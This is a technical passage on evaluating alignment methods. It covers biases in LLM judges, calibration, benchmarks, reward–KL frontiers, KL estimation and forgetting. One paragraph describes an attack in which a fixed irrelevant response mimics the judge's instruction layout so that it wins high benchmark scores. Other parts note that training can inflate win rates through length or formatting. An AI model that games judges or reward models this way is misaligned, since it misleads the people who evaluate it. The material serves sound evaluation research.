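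The observed 58 per cent has a standard error of 3.5 points. Dividing by 0.4 to convert this to the true scale gives 8.7 points, so the 95 per cent interval for the true win rate runs from 53 to 87 per cent. With a perfect judge, the standard error on 200 prompts would be 3.2 points. The judge with 70 per cent accuracy would need about 1,450 prompts to match that.

Error of this kind hides differences but does not reverse them on average, and two equal models still score 50 per cent. That changes if the judge is better at recognising one model's wins than the other's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that it holds for win rates too. If the judge recognises a model's true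 wins with probability $q_1$ and its true losses with probability $q_0$,

$$p = q_1 w + (1-q_0)(1-w)$$

Setting both $q_1$ and $q_0$ to $a$ gives the earlier formula. If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7, a model exactly as good as its opponent gets a win rate of 60 per cent. Using more prompts would reduce the sampling error but leave this bias unchanged.

Repeating a comparison can remove the random error that comes from the judge's own sampling. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, though for half the pairs the figure was 6 per cent or less. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so ordinary comparisons may be steadier. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat majority 95 per cent of the time.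 However, voting cannot correct errors the judge makes consistently, such as missing the same factual mistake every time.

### Position

A judge with position bias favours a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure this by showing the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the first response is much better) to −2 (the second is). Let $q$ be the judge's preference for a given candidate and $b$ the effect of appearing first. The score is $q+b$ when the candidate comes first and $-q+b$ when it comes second, so half the difference between the two scores gives $q$ and half their sum gives $b$. If the judge calls the candidate much better when it comes first (+2) but declares a tie after the swap (0), both $q$ and $b$ equal 1, which means half of the original margin came from position.

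Mikhailov and colleagues ran 12 judges on PRIMEAPE, showing each pair of responses in both orders. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0 per cent of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2 per cent. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good methods with such a judge and always puts method A first. If the judge splits the other 80.8 per cent of comparisons evenly, A gets a win rate of 55.4 per cent.

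The size and direction of position bias depend on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first slot in both orders in 45.7 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders on a set of summaries, it chose the second 794 times and the first once. Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, but measured it on pairs of identical responses, where a tie is the obvious verdict. A judge with little average bias can still give unstable verdicts. Qwen3-32B had almost no average bias on PRIMEAPE, yet only 68 per cent of its verdicts stayed the same after the responses were swapped. On long texts, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6 per cent of the pairs in one dataset.

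Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), on video editing, human edits beat AI edits 55.6 per cent of the time when shown first and 20.2 per cent when shown second, even though repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent.

Randomising the order of the responses removes the bias towards either method on average but leaves random error. A judge that always picks the first response then chooses between the methods at random, so the win rate still shrinks towards 50 per cent. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgements but identifies the affected pairs. Suppose that on 200 prompts, A wins 90 in both orders, B wins 60 in both, and the verdict changes with the order on 50. The true preference on those 50 remains unknown. Counting them as ties gives A a win rate of 57.5 per cent, and discarding them gives 60 per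 cent, but only on the pairs that were easy for the judge to separate.

Soumik tested the rule that turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. On MT-Bench it raised agreement with people by between 0.7 and 4.7 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by up to 11 points. LLMBar's labels contain no ties, so every tie counted as a mistake. In a win rate, a tie differs from the correct verdict by only half a point, so the rule does less harm there than in the LLMBar test.

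Rating each response separately keeps competing responses out of the prompt, but order within the scoring rubric can still affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared fixed and balanced rubric orderings. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked response differed between the two for 21 to 38 per cent of prompts. Ratings can also cluster, which makes it hard to distinguish two good methods. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. After alignment training, the models' ratings clustered around 8.

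### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so to establish bias, researchers have to show that a judge rewards length beyond its value. One way is to compare the judge's choices with people's on the same pairs. In PRIMEAPE, the 12 judges chose the longer response 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for people. For overall quality, the judges chose the longer response more often than people did by 9.1 percentage points when it was at least twice as long as the other, but the difference was close to zero when the lengths were similar.

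*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a different measure, the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The same calculation works for reward models. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests, the FsfairX reward model was right on 95 per cent of pairs when the preferred response was longer and 78 per cent when it was shorter, a gap of 17 points.

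Experiments can hold the content roughly fixed. Soumik paired 50 responses with padded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the padded version minus the share favoring the original. The table also includes a similar test of formatting, in which two versions had the same content but one used Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points.

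| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A method that lengthens responses would therefore get a higher win rate with Llama as the judge and perhaps a slightly lower one with Claude. Such lengthening is common. For example, DPO on FsfairX's labels made Llama-3-8B's responses longer. Training with a reward model that overvalues length can make a model write longer answers, and a judge with the same bias will then rate those answers as better.

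Telling the judge to ignore length does little. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, added such an instruction for four judges of scientific answers, and at least 97 per cent of verdicts stayed the same. The usual remedy is a statistical adjustment, the length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval 2. It takes three steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts each verdict from the model being tested, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length difference passes through a function that levels off, so that each extra word counts for less.
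2. Set the length difference to zero and leave the other terms as they are.
3. Compute the predicted chance of winning on each prompt and average the results.

Suppose that, leaving aside the difficulty term, the regression attributes 0.1 of a model's log-odds of winning to its general ability and 0.3 to its longer answers. The raw win rate is $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60 per cent, and the length-controlled one is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5 per cent, so controlling for length removes three quarters of the model's lead over 50 per cent.

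That is the right result if the extra length was padding, but the regression uses only the judge's verdicts, so it cannot separate a reward for length from a reward for what the extra words contain. Soumik also cut each of 25 complete answers to about 40 per cent of its length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88 per cent of the time, as they should. If one training method produced the complete answers and another the cut ones, length control could remove much of the first method's deserved lead.

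PRIMEAPE's annotators chose the longer response more often than not, so removing the whole effect of length from a win rate also removes some preference that people share. Hou and colleagues found no significant human preference for length in 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers, which makes full adjustment easier to defend for that kind of question. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) suggests regressing the difference between the judge's and people's scores on length. This counts the judge's preference for length as bias only where it exceeds people's own, but it requires human scores.

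Length control can also favour methods that shorten answers. The penalised GRM labels gave both Llama and Gemma their best length-controlled win rates, but Gemma's answers became about a fifth shorter and its raw win rate was 50.0 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent without the penalty. Which version of Gemma is better depends on whether the missing text was useful, which neither win rate measures.

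### Style

Formatting had a larger effect than padding on four of Soumik's five judges. To check whether the Markdown versions were easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they preferred Markdown 57 per cent of the time. Four of the judges preferred it on 73 to 97 per cent of the same pairs, while GPT-4o was close to the human figure. The sample is small, but most of the judges differed widely from the two people.

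Zhou and colleagues tested whether such features can overturn a correct verdict. They had a language model rewrite human-labelled pairs of responses, adding a feature to the worse response and removing it from the better one. Across 18 judges, including reward models, the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 11 to 74 per cent for length and from 12 to 62 per cent for attractive formatting.

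These rates include some ordinary noise. Across the benchmark's 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is clear evidence of bias. A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs does not show how susceptible it is to bias. Two of the reward models were each right on 83 per cent of those pairs, but after the pairs were altered, one got 11 per cent of its previously correct verdicts wrong and the other 23 per cent.

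A training method can raise a model's win rate by teaching it to use more headings and lists, even if the content stays the same. Length control doesn't correct for this, except where heavily formatted answers are also longer. Soumik found that asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the formatting before judging is more thorough, but it also discards tables and lists that help the reader.

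### Self-preference

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated these possibilities by comparing the ranks that different models gave the same answer. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The paper defines self-preference as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it.

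On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each model preferred its own answer would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99 per cent of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and its self-preference was a moderate 0.97 places. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so nobody knows yet whether a model's ranking of its own answers is closer to expert opinion than the other judges' rankings are.

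Mikhailov and colleagues, who had human labels, found self-preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model.

Hiding the models' names is a weak safeguard against self-preference. The judges tested by Ansari and colleagues favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. The judges probably respond to familiar style or reasoning. This matters for alignment methods because preference data often contain another model's writing. If two methods use the same reference model and the same data, a related judge may favour both equally, so that the bias largely cancels. The bias may not cancel if one method trains on responses from the judge's family and the other on its own samples. For example, the chosen responses in Olmo 3's preference data came from a Qwen model, so a Qwen judge might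 favour a model trained on them. Researchers can choose a judge unrelated to the models and the data, though unrelated judges may still share preferences.

### Several judges

Judges make many of the same mistakes, which limits how much combining them reduces error. If their mistakes were independent, three judges that are each right 70 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time, and five would do so 84 per cent of the time. On PRIMEAPE, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was also wrong 69 per cent of the time. In 8.9 per cent of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label. Their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge.

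*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for three LLM judges, whose combined verdict never beat the most accurate single judge in its main comparison. That standard is hard to meet because the researchers picked the best judge using the same human labels they used to score it. Without such labels, using a panel avoids relying on a single judge that may be the worst of the group. A panel of judges from different companies also dilutes each judge's self-preference, but it keeps any bias they share, such as favoring Markdown.

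### Calibration against human labels

If people label a sample of the pairs, a researcher can estimate the judge's accuracy and undo the shrinkage. Lee and colleagues recommend three steps. Estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the labelled pairs, measure the judge's win rate $\hat p$ on the full test set, and solve the general formula for the true win rate:

$$\hat w = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

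For the judge with 70 per cent accuracy, this correction turns an observed win rate of 58 per cent back into $0.28/0.4$, or 70 per cent. It also adds uncertainty, because the estimates of the judge's accuracy contain sampling error. Suppose the labelled sample holds 100 true wins and 100 true losses. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the standard error on 200 test prompts is then 12.3 points, compared with 8.7 if the judge's accuracy were known exactly. Even with unlimited test prompts, it would still be 8.7 points, whereas 200 human labels without the judge would give 3.2. A more accurate judge can be worthwhile, since at 90 per cent accuracy and with unlimited prompts the standard error falls to 2.9 points.

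Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. It takes the win rate from the human-labelled sample and adds a weighted difference between the judge's win rate on the full test set and the judge's win rate on that sample. The weight falls towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two corrections on real human preferences, with labels for a tenth of the data. The 90 per cent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for the formula above and 35 to 44 points for the basic version of prediction-powered inference. *DIAL* (2026) also corrects judge verdicts with human labels, but it combines several judges. It removes the effects of order from their verdicts, then fits the verdicts to a small number of human comparisons.

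When two methods are compared, the judge may also be more accurate on one method's responses than on the other's. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the mix of good and bad responses changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler gives an example in which the error rates changed. Two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect, a checkable task rather than a preference comparison. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher.

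| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One calibration shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, and the shared calibration magnified the resulting error. Using separate labels for each model restored the right sign but overstated the lead. Comparing alignment methods therefore means labelling responses from each method, and doing so again if further training changes how the model writes. Calibration can correct for position, length and style together without identifying which caused the error, but it reproduces any bias in the human labels.

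### The benchmarks in use

MT-Bench popularised LLM judges in 2023. According to Soumik, GPT-4's verdicts on it agreed with human verdicts more than 80 per cent of the time. AlpacaEval used LLM judges on a larger set of instructions, and its second version controlled for length after researchers saw that longer answers scored higher. Arena-Hard followed with harder prompts from real users.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that giving the same irrelevant response to every prompt can produce a high score. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge misidentified the material it was supposed to compare. The response achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and also scored highly on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce such a text by accident, so the attack threatens public leaderboards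 more than it threatens a careful comparison of two methods.

All three benchmarks still appear in 2026 papers on alignment methods. Shinoda and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and Yang and colleagues used Arena-Hard for their variant of DPO. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents another variant, used AlpacaEval 2 with the answers in randomised order and reported win rates with and without length control. Those precautions address position and length bias, but not formatting bias or self-preference. Because the judge on AlpacaEval 2 is also the opponent, any preference for its own answers lowers every method's win rate, especially for methods whose style is least like its own.

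## Reward gained for a given drift from the starting model

Even with a perfect judge or reward model, comparing methods by score alone can be unfair, because a method can gain reward by moving further from the reference model. In the toy case of the two rice answers, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the optimum's average reward from 0.94 to 1.20, but only by increasing the KL divergence from 0.31 to 1.20. If two laboratories reported only these rewards, their methods would seem to differ in quality.

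The same problem arises with real models. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO", trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO and two related methods, LN-DPO and SimPO, which divide each response's log-probability by its length. Of these two, only LN-DPO keeps the reference model in its loss. The table shows the best results from a search over each method's settings. The last row is KL divided by mean length.

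| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| KL per response | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Mean length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL per token | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO reached almost the same reward, but LN-DPO drifted 26 per cent less than DPO. Part of this difference comes from response length. The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a method that shortens responses lowers their KL even if the drift per token stays the same. SimPO drifted slightly further per token than DPO.

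### The frontier and a method's curve

Comparing methods at equal drift removes this advantage. For a KL budget $\varepsilon$, the reward–KL frontier is the highest average reward that any model can reach within the budget:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

This is the RLHF objective with the KL penalty replaced by a limit on KL. Each value of $\lambda$ corresponds to one point on the frontier, where the slope is also $\lambda$. At the toy optimum for $\lambda = 0.5$, an extra 0.01 of KL adds about 0.005 of reward. The slope falls as the limit rises, so each further unit of KL adds less reward. The definition does not depend on the training method, so the frontier bounds the reward that any method, including best-of-N, can reach at a given KL.

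A model falls below the frontier when some of its drift from the reference model doesn't increase its reward. Suppose the good rice answer has two equally good wordings, and the reference model gives each of them 15 per cent of the time. The optimal model gives each 34 per cent of the time. A model that gives one wording 68 per cent of the time and never gives the other gets the same reward of 0.94, but its KL is 0.78 instead of 0.31. At a KL of 0.78, the optimal model would give a good answer 89 per cent of the time and get a reward of 1.12.

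To draw a trained method's curve, researchers save checkpoints during a run and have each one answer the same held-out prompts. They plot each checkpoint's gain in reward over the reference model against its KL divergence from that model. The curve starts at zero on both axes. For best-of-N, they plot one point for each value of N.

A curve from one run can understate how well a method performs. A checkpoint that passes a KL of 3 on the way to 9 may be worse than a model trained by the same method with a larger $\lambda$ that settled at 3. Training a separate model for each $\lambda$ avoids this but takes far more compute.

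### Estimating KL from samples

KL is an average over every possible response, so for a real model researchers have to estimate it. The simplest way is to draw $M$ responses from the trained model and average the log-ratio:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{\pi(y_m\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m\mid x)}$$

This estimate is right on average but noisy. At the toy optimum, a good answer contributes 0.82 and a bad one −0.78. A sample of two good answers and three bad ones gives an estimate of −0.14, although the true KL is 0.31 and KL is never negative.

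A popular variant, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ to each term. This addition keeps every term from being negative, and because it averages zero, the estimate is still right on average. In the toy case, the two answers now contribute 0.26 and 0.40, and the spread is less than a tenth of what it was. The variant becomes unreliable when the trained model almost never gives a response that the reference model often gives. If a response's probability falls from one half to one in 10,000, a single sample of it contributes almost 5,000, while any set of samples without it gives too low an estimate.

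Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, tested KL estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. Its KL divergence from the starting model averaged 6.76 over 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. Schulman's variant had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged 6.28, an error they attributed to numerical instability.

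The paper's estimator computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. Its estimates are never negative and had a standard deviation of 0.11. Getting the standard deviation that low without this estimator would take about twice as many samples. The method adds little computation because both models already produce a probability for every possible next token.

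The choice of estimator also affects training, because training uses the penalty's gradient. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with theirs, varying the penalty, and pooled the results. Models trained with their estimator accounted for 76 per cent of the points on the best reward–KL curve. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that Schulman's variant gives biased gradients when used as the penalty, whether in the reward or in the loss. Two runs with the same $\lambda$ but different estimators can therefore optimise different objectives, so $\lambda$ is a poor substitute for measuring KL after training.

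KL values also depend on sampling settings. Ahrabian and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, so their KL values are safer to compare with one another than with those from other studies.

For best-of-N, the KL follows from N. If ties in reward are so rare that they can be ignored, the KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and ties only lower it. That gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 8.21 for N = 10,000. Each doubling of N adds at most 0.69, so the cost of best-of-N grows exponentially with the drift it achieves.

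### The largest possible gain

A method's curve shows how it compares with its rivals, but the room left for improvement depends on where the frontier lies. Earlier theory gave only an upper bound, proportional to the square root of the KL, and needed an assumption about how rewards are distributed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact gain without that assumption. Their proof starts from the same rearrangement as DPO, which writes the reward as $\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\lambda\log Z$. Averaging this sum over the optimal model's responses turns the log-ratio into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Averaging over the reference model's responses turns it into $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)$. The $Z$ term is the same in both averages, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

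$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. In the toy case it is 0.306 + 0.302, or 0.608. Multiplying by a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives 0.304, which is the rise in average reward from 0.64 to 0.94.

In the special case where the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the two KL terms are equal and the gain is again a square-root function of KL, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A KL of 2 then gives a gain of two standard deviations, and a KL of 8 gives a gain of four.

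As it stands, the formula is no help in predicting the gain, because it requires the optimal model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove that requirement by rewriting the gain in terms of the reference model. Let $w(y) = e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}/Z(x)$ be the factor by which the optimal model multiplies a response's probability. Under the reference model, $w$ averages 1, and the optimal model's average reward is the reference model's average of $w \times r$. The gain is therefore the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance:

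$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right)$$

For the two rice answers, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ is 4.86 and the calculation runs as follows:

| Answer | Probability under reference model | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.64) | Weight $w$ | Weight minus 1 | Probability × both differences |
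|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 2.27 | 1.27 | 0.213 |
| Bad | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.46 | −0.54 | 0.091 |
| **Gain** | | | | | | **0.304** |

The result matches the Jeffreys calculation but uses only the reference model's probabilities and the rewards. A developer can therefore estimate the limit before training anything:

1. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
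2. Choose a $\lambda$, compute the weights and take the covariance, which estimates the gain.
3. Estimate the KL as the weighted mean reward divided by $\lambda$, minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$. In the toy case this is 0.944/0.5 − ln 4.86, or 0.31.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of $\lambda$, using the same samples, to trace the frontier.

(Measuring the gain with a second reward in the same formula shows what training on a proxy does to the gold reward.)

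The method works poorly at high KL because a small $\lambda$ puts almost all the weight on the few best samples. An estimate from $n$ samples also cannot exceed a KL of $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that curves from 10 or 100 samples stopped early and understated the achievable reward, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincided over most of the range.

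### How close current methods come

They then compared four methods with the limit on two tasks. For safety, they trained Zephyr-7B on BeaverTails, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For summarisation, they trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. They ran 13 to 18 hyperparameter settings for each trained method on each task. The table gives the largest gain in reward within the KL range that the estimated limit covers (0 to 9.14 for BeaverTails and 0 to 7.96 for TL;DR). Brackets show the range from the worst setting to the best.

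| | BeaverTails | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.12 (1.89 to 2.12) | 0.282 (0.175 to 0.282) |
| PPO | 2.08 (0.92 to 2.08) | 0.214 (0.011 to 0.214) |
| DPO | 1.69 (0.51 to 1.69) | 0.218 (0.044 to 0.218) |

GRPO's best run reached 77 per cent of the limit's largest gain on BeaverTails and 73 per cent on TL;DR. These maxima can occur at different KLs, so the table does not show the gap at equal drift, but the plotted curves do. On both tasks, the trained methods lie well below the limit at every KL tested, while best-of-N stays close to it.

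At high KL, best-of-N and the estimated limit nearly tie partly because of how the limit is estimated. The estimate uses 10,000 samples per prompt, and at the smallest $\lambda$ it gives nearly all the weight to the best one. Best-of-10,000 also picks the best of 10,000 samples, so the two must agree there. The BeaverTails KL range ends at 9.14, just below the maximum of 9.21 that 10,000 samples allow, and the true limit may be higher than the estimate. The agreement at moderate KL is stronger evidence that best-of-N is close to the limit, because the estimate there barely changes when the number of samples increases from 1,000 to 10,000.

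Theory doesn't establish how close to optimal best-of-N should be. Earlier proofs showed that some gap remains at any finite N, and that this gap shrinks to zero as N grows if the reward is linear and each token is independent of earlier ones. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the more realistic case in which tokens depend on earlier ones.

The shortfall of the trained methods is harder to dismiss, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose each method's best run by the same reward that they report, which favours the trained methods. The order among the three is less certain, because PPO's results depend so heavily on its settings that a single run could have supported almost any conclusion about it. On TL;DR, they left PPO's two best runs out of the main plot because the results were so noisy, and the best of the remaining runs gained 0.187.

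Two things may have lowered DPO's results. DPO trains without the reward model that scores it, so any disagreement between its preference pairs and that model counts against it. Its best run was also at a corner of the search grid on both tasks, with the lowest $\lambda$, learning rate and batch size tested on BeaverTails and the highest of all three on TL;DR. A wider search might have found better settings.

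Nobody has established why training falls short of the limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may use too few samples per prompt, or that the rewards may be badly calibrated. The limit also allows any distribution over responses for each prompt, and a single network may be unable to produce the right distribution for every prompt.

Best-of-N is efficient in KL but requires a lot of computation. Approaching the limit at the high end took almost 10,000 samples for every prompt. That makes it useful for comparison with other methods but impractical to deploy.

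### Area under the curve

When a study has many runs, one number per curve is convenient. The area under the reward–KL curve is

$$A = \int_0^{K} \Delta(k)\, dk$$

where $\Delta(k)$ is the method's gain in reward at a KL of $k$, and $K$ is the end of the range. Suppose the checkpoints of a run have gains of 0, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 at KLs of 0, 2, 4 and 8. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 1.0 + 2.4 + 6.0, or 9.4. Dividing by $K$ gives the average gain over the range, here about 1.2.

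The area is hard to interpret without $K$. A run that followed the same curve but stopped at a KL of 4 would have an area of 3.4, although it gained the same reward at every drift it reached. A method that gains more reward for the same drift but stops drifting early could score below a less efficient one that keeps going. Areas are therefore comparable only over the same KL range, with a stated rule for runs that end early.

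The area cannot exceed the peak gain multiplied by $K$, which gives a quick check on published figures. For PPO on TL;DR, the largest gain in the sweep was 0.214 and the range $K$ was 7.96, so the area can be at most 1.70. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report five areas for PPO on this task, one per seed. Four are above the bound, between 2.2 and 2.4, and the fifth, 1.7, would require the run to hold its peak gain from the start. GRPO's areas stay within its bound of 2.24.

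The paper defines the measure only as the area under the curve of reward gain against KL, and doesn't give the KL range or the settings for these runs. A wider range, or runs with higher peaks than any in the sweep, would explain the excess, but the paper gives no explanation. Without one, these areas can't be reliably compared with the peak gains.

### What a unit of KL costs

Comparing methods on the frontier assumes that every unit of KL is equally harmful, which is at best roughly true. If training makes a model open every reply with a polite sentence that the reference model used once in 1,000 replies, and nothing else changes, the KL is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. If training instead makes the model always give a wrong drug dose that the reference model gave one time in ten, the KL is only $\ln 10$, or 2.3. KL also reflects only the prompts on which researchers measure it, so KL measured on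 safety prompts can miss damage to the model's arithmetic.

The best evidence that KL tracks lost ability comes from checkable tasks rather than preference data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning in some runs and GRPO without a KL penalty in others. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of skill on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less of their earlier ability. Across both kinds of training, KL on the new task explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting. In a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence, it explained 96 per cent, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent.

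A further experiment on the classifier suggests that drift itself causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which labels would solve the new task with the least possible KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science task, they also tried SimPO with fixed responses. It caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so a preference loss alone does not protect against forgetting. Training on the model's own responses did reduce it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, though in its simplified simulations the order can reverse when the starting distribution has a single peak.

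Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL in the opposite direction to the frontier. They average the log-ratio over the reference model's outputs rather than the trained model's, which predicted forgetting in the classifier slightly better (96 per cent against 93). A model that always gives the good rice answer has a KL of 1.20 in the frontier's direction but an infinite KL in the other, because it never gives an answer that the reference model gave 70 per cent of the time. The frontier therefore penalises models only lightly for dropping some kinds of response altogether.

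Other studies have found a weaker link between drift and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned models on news-style and biomedical documents, then compared their KL with how much ability they lost in mathematics and in following instructions. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, where a positive value means that more drift went with more forgetting. Each correlation is based on only six data points, and the 95 per cent interval around +0.54 runs from −0.48 to 0.94, so the results neither confirm nor refute the link.

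Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct exception in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a Qwen model on science questions, then continued training it with a variant of GRPO. After GRPO, the model had a larger KL from the original than after supervised fine-tuning alone, but it kept more of its earlier skills. It also kept about 68 per cent of the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the original model used for the task, compared with 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone. The result comes from one small model. It and Shenfeld and colleagues' finding could both be right, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks and Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.

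Researchers can also measure the loss of capability directly. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as

$$F(\pi) = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi)$$

where $C$ is a model's average score on a set of general benchmarks. A model that falls from 60 to 58.5 per cent has an $F$ of 1.5 points.

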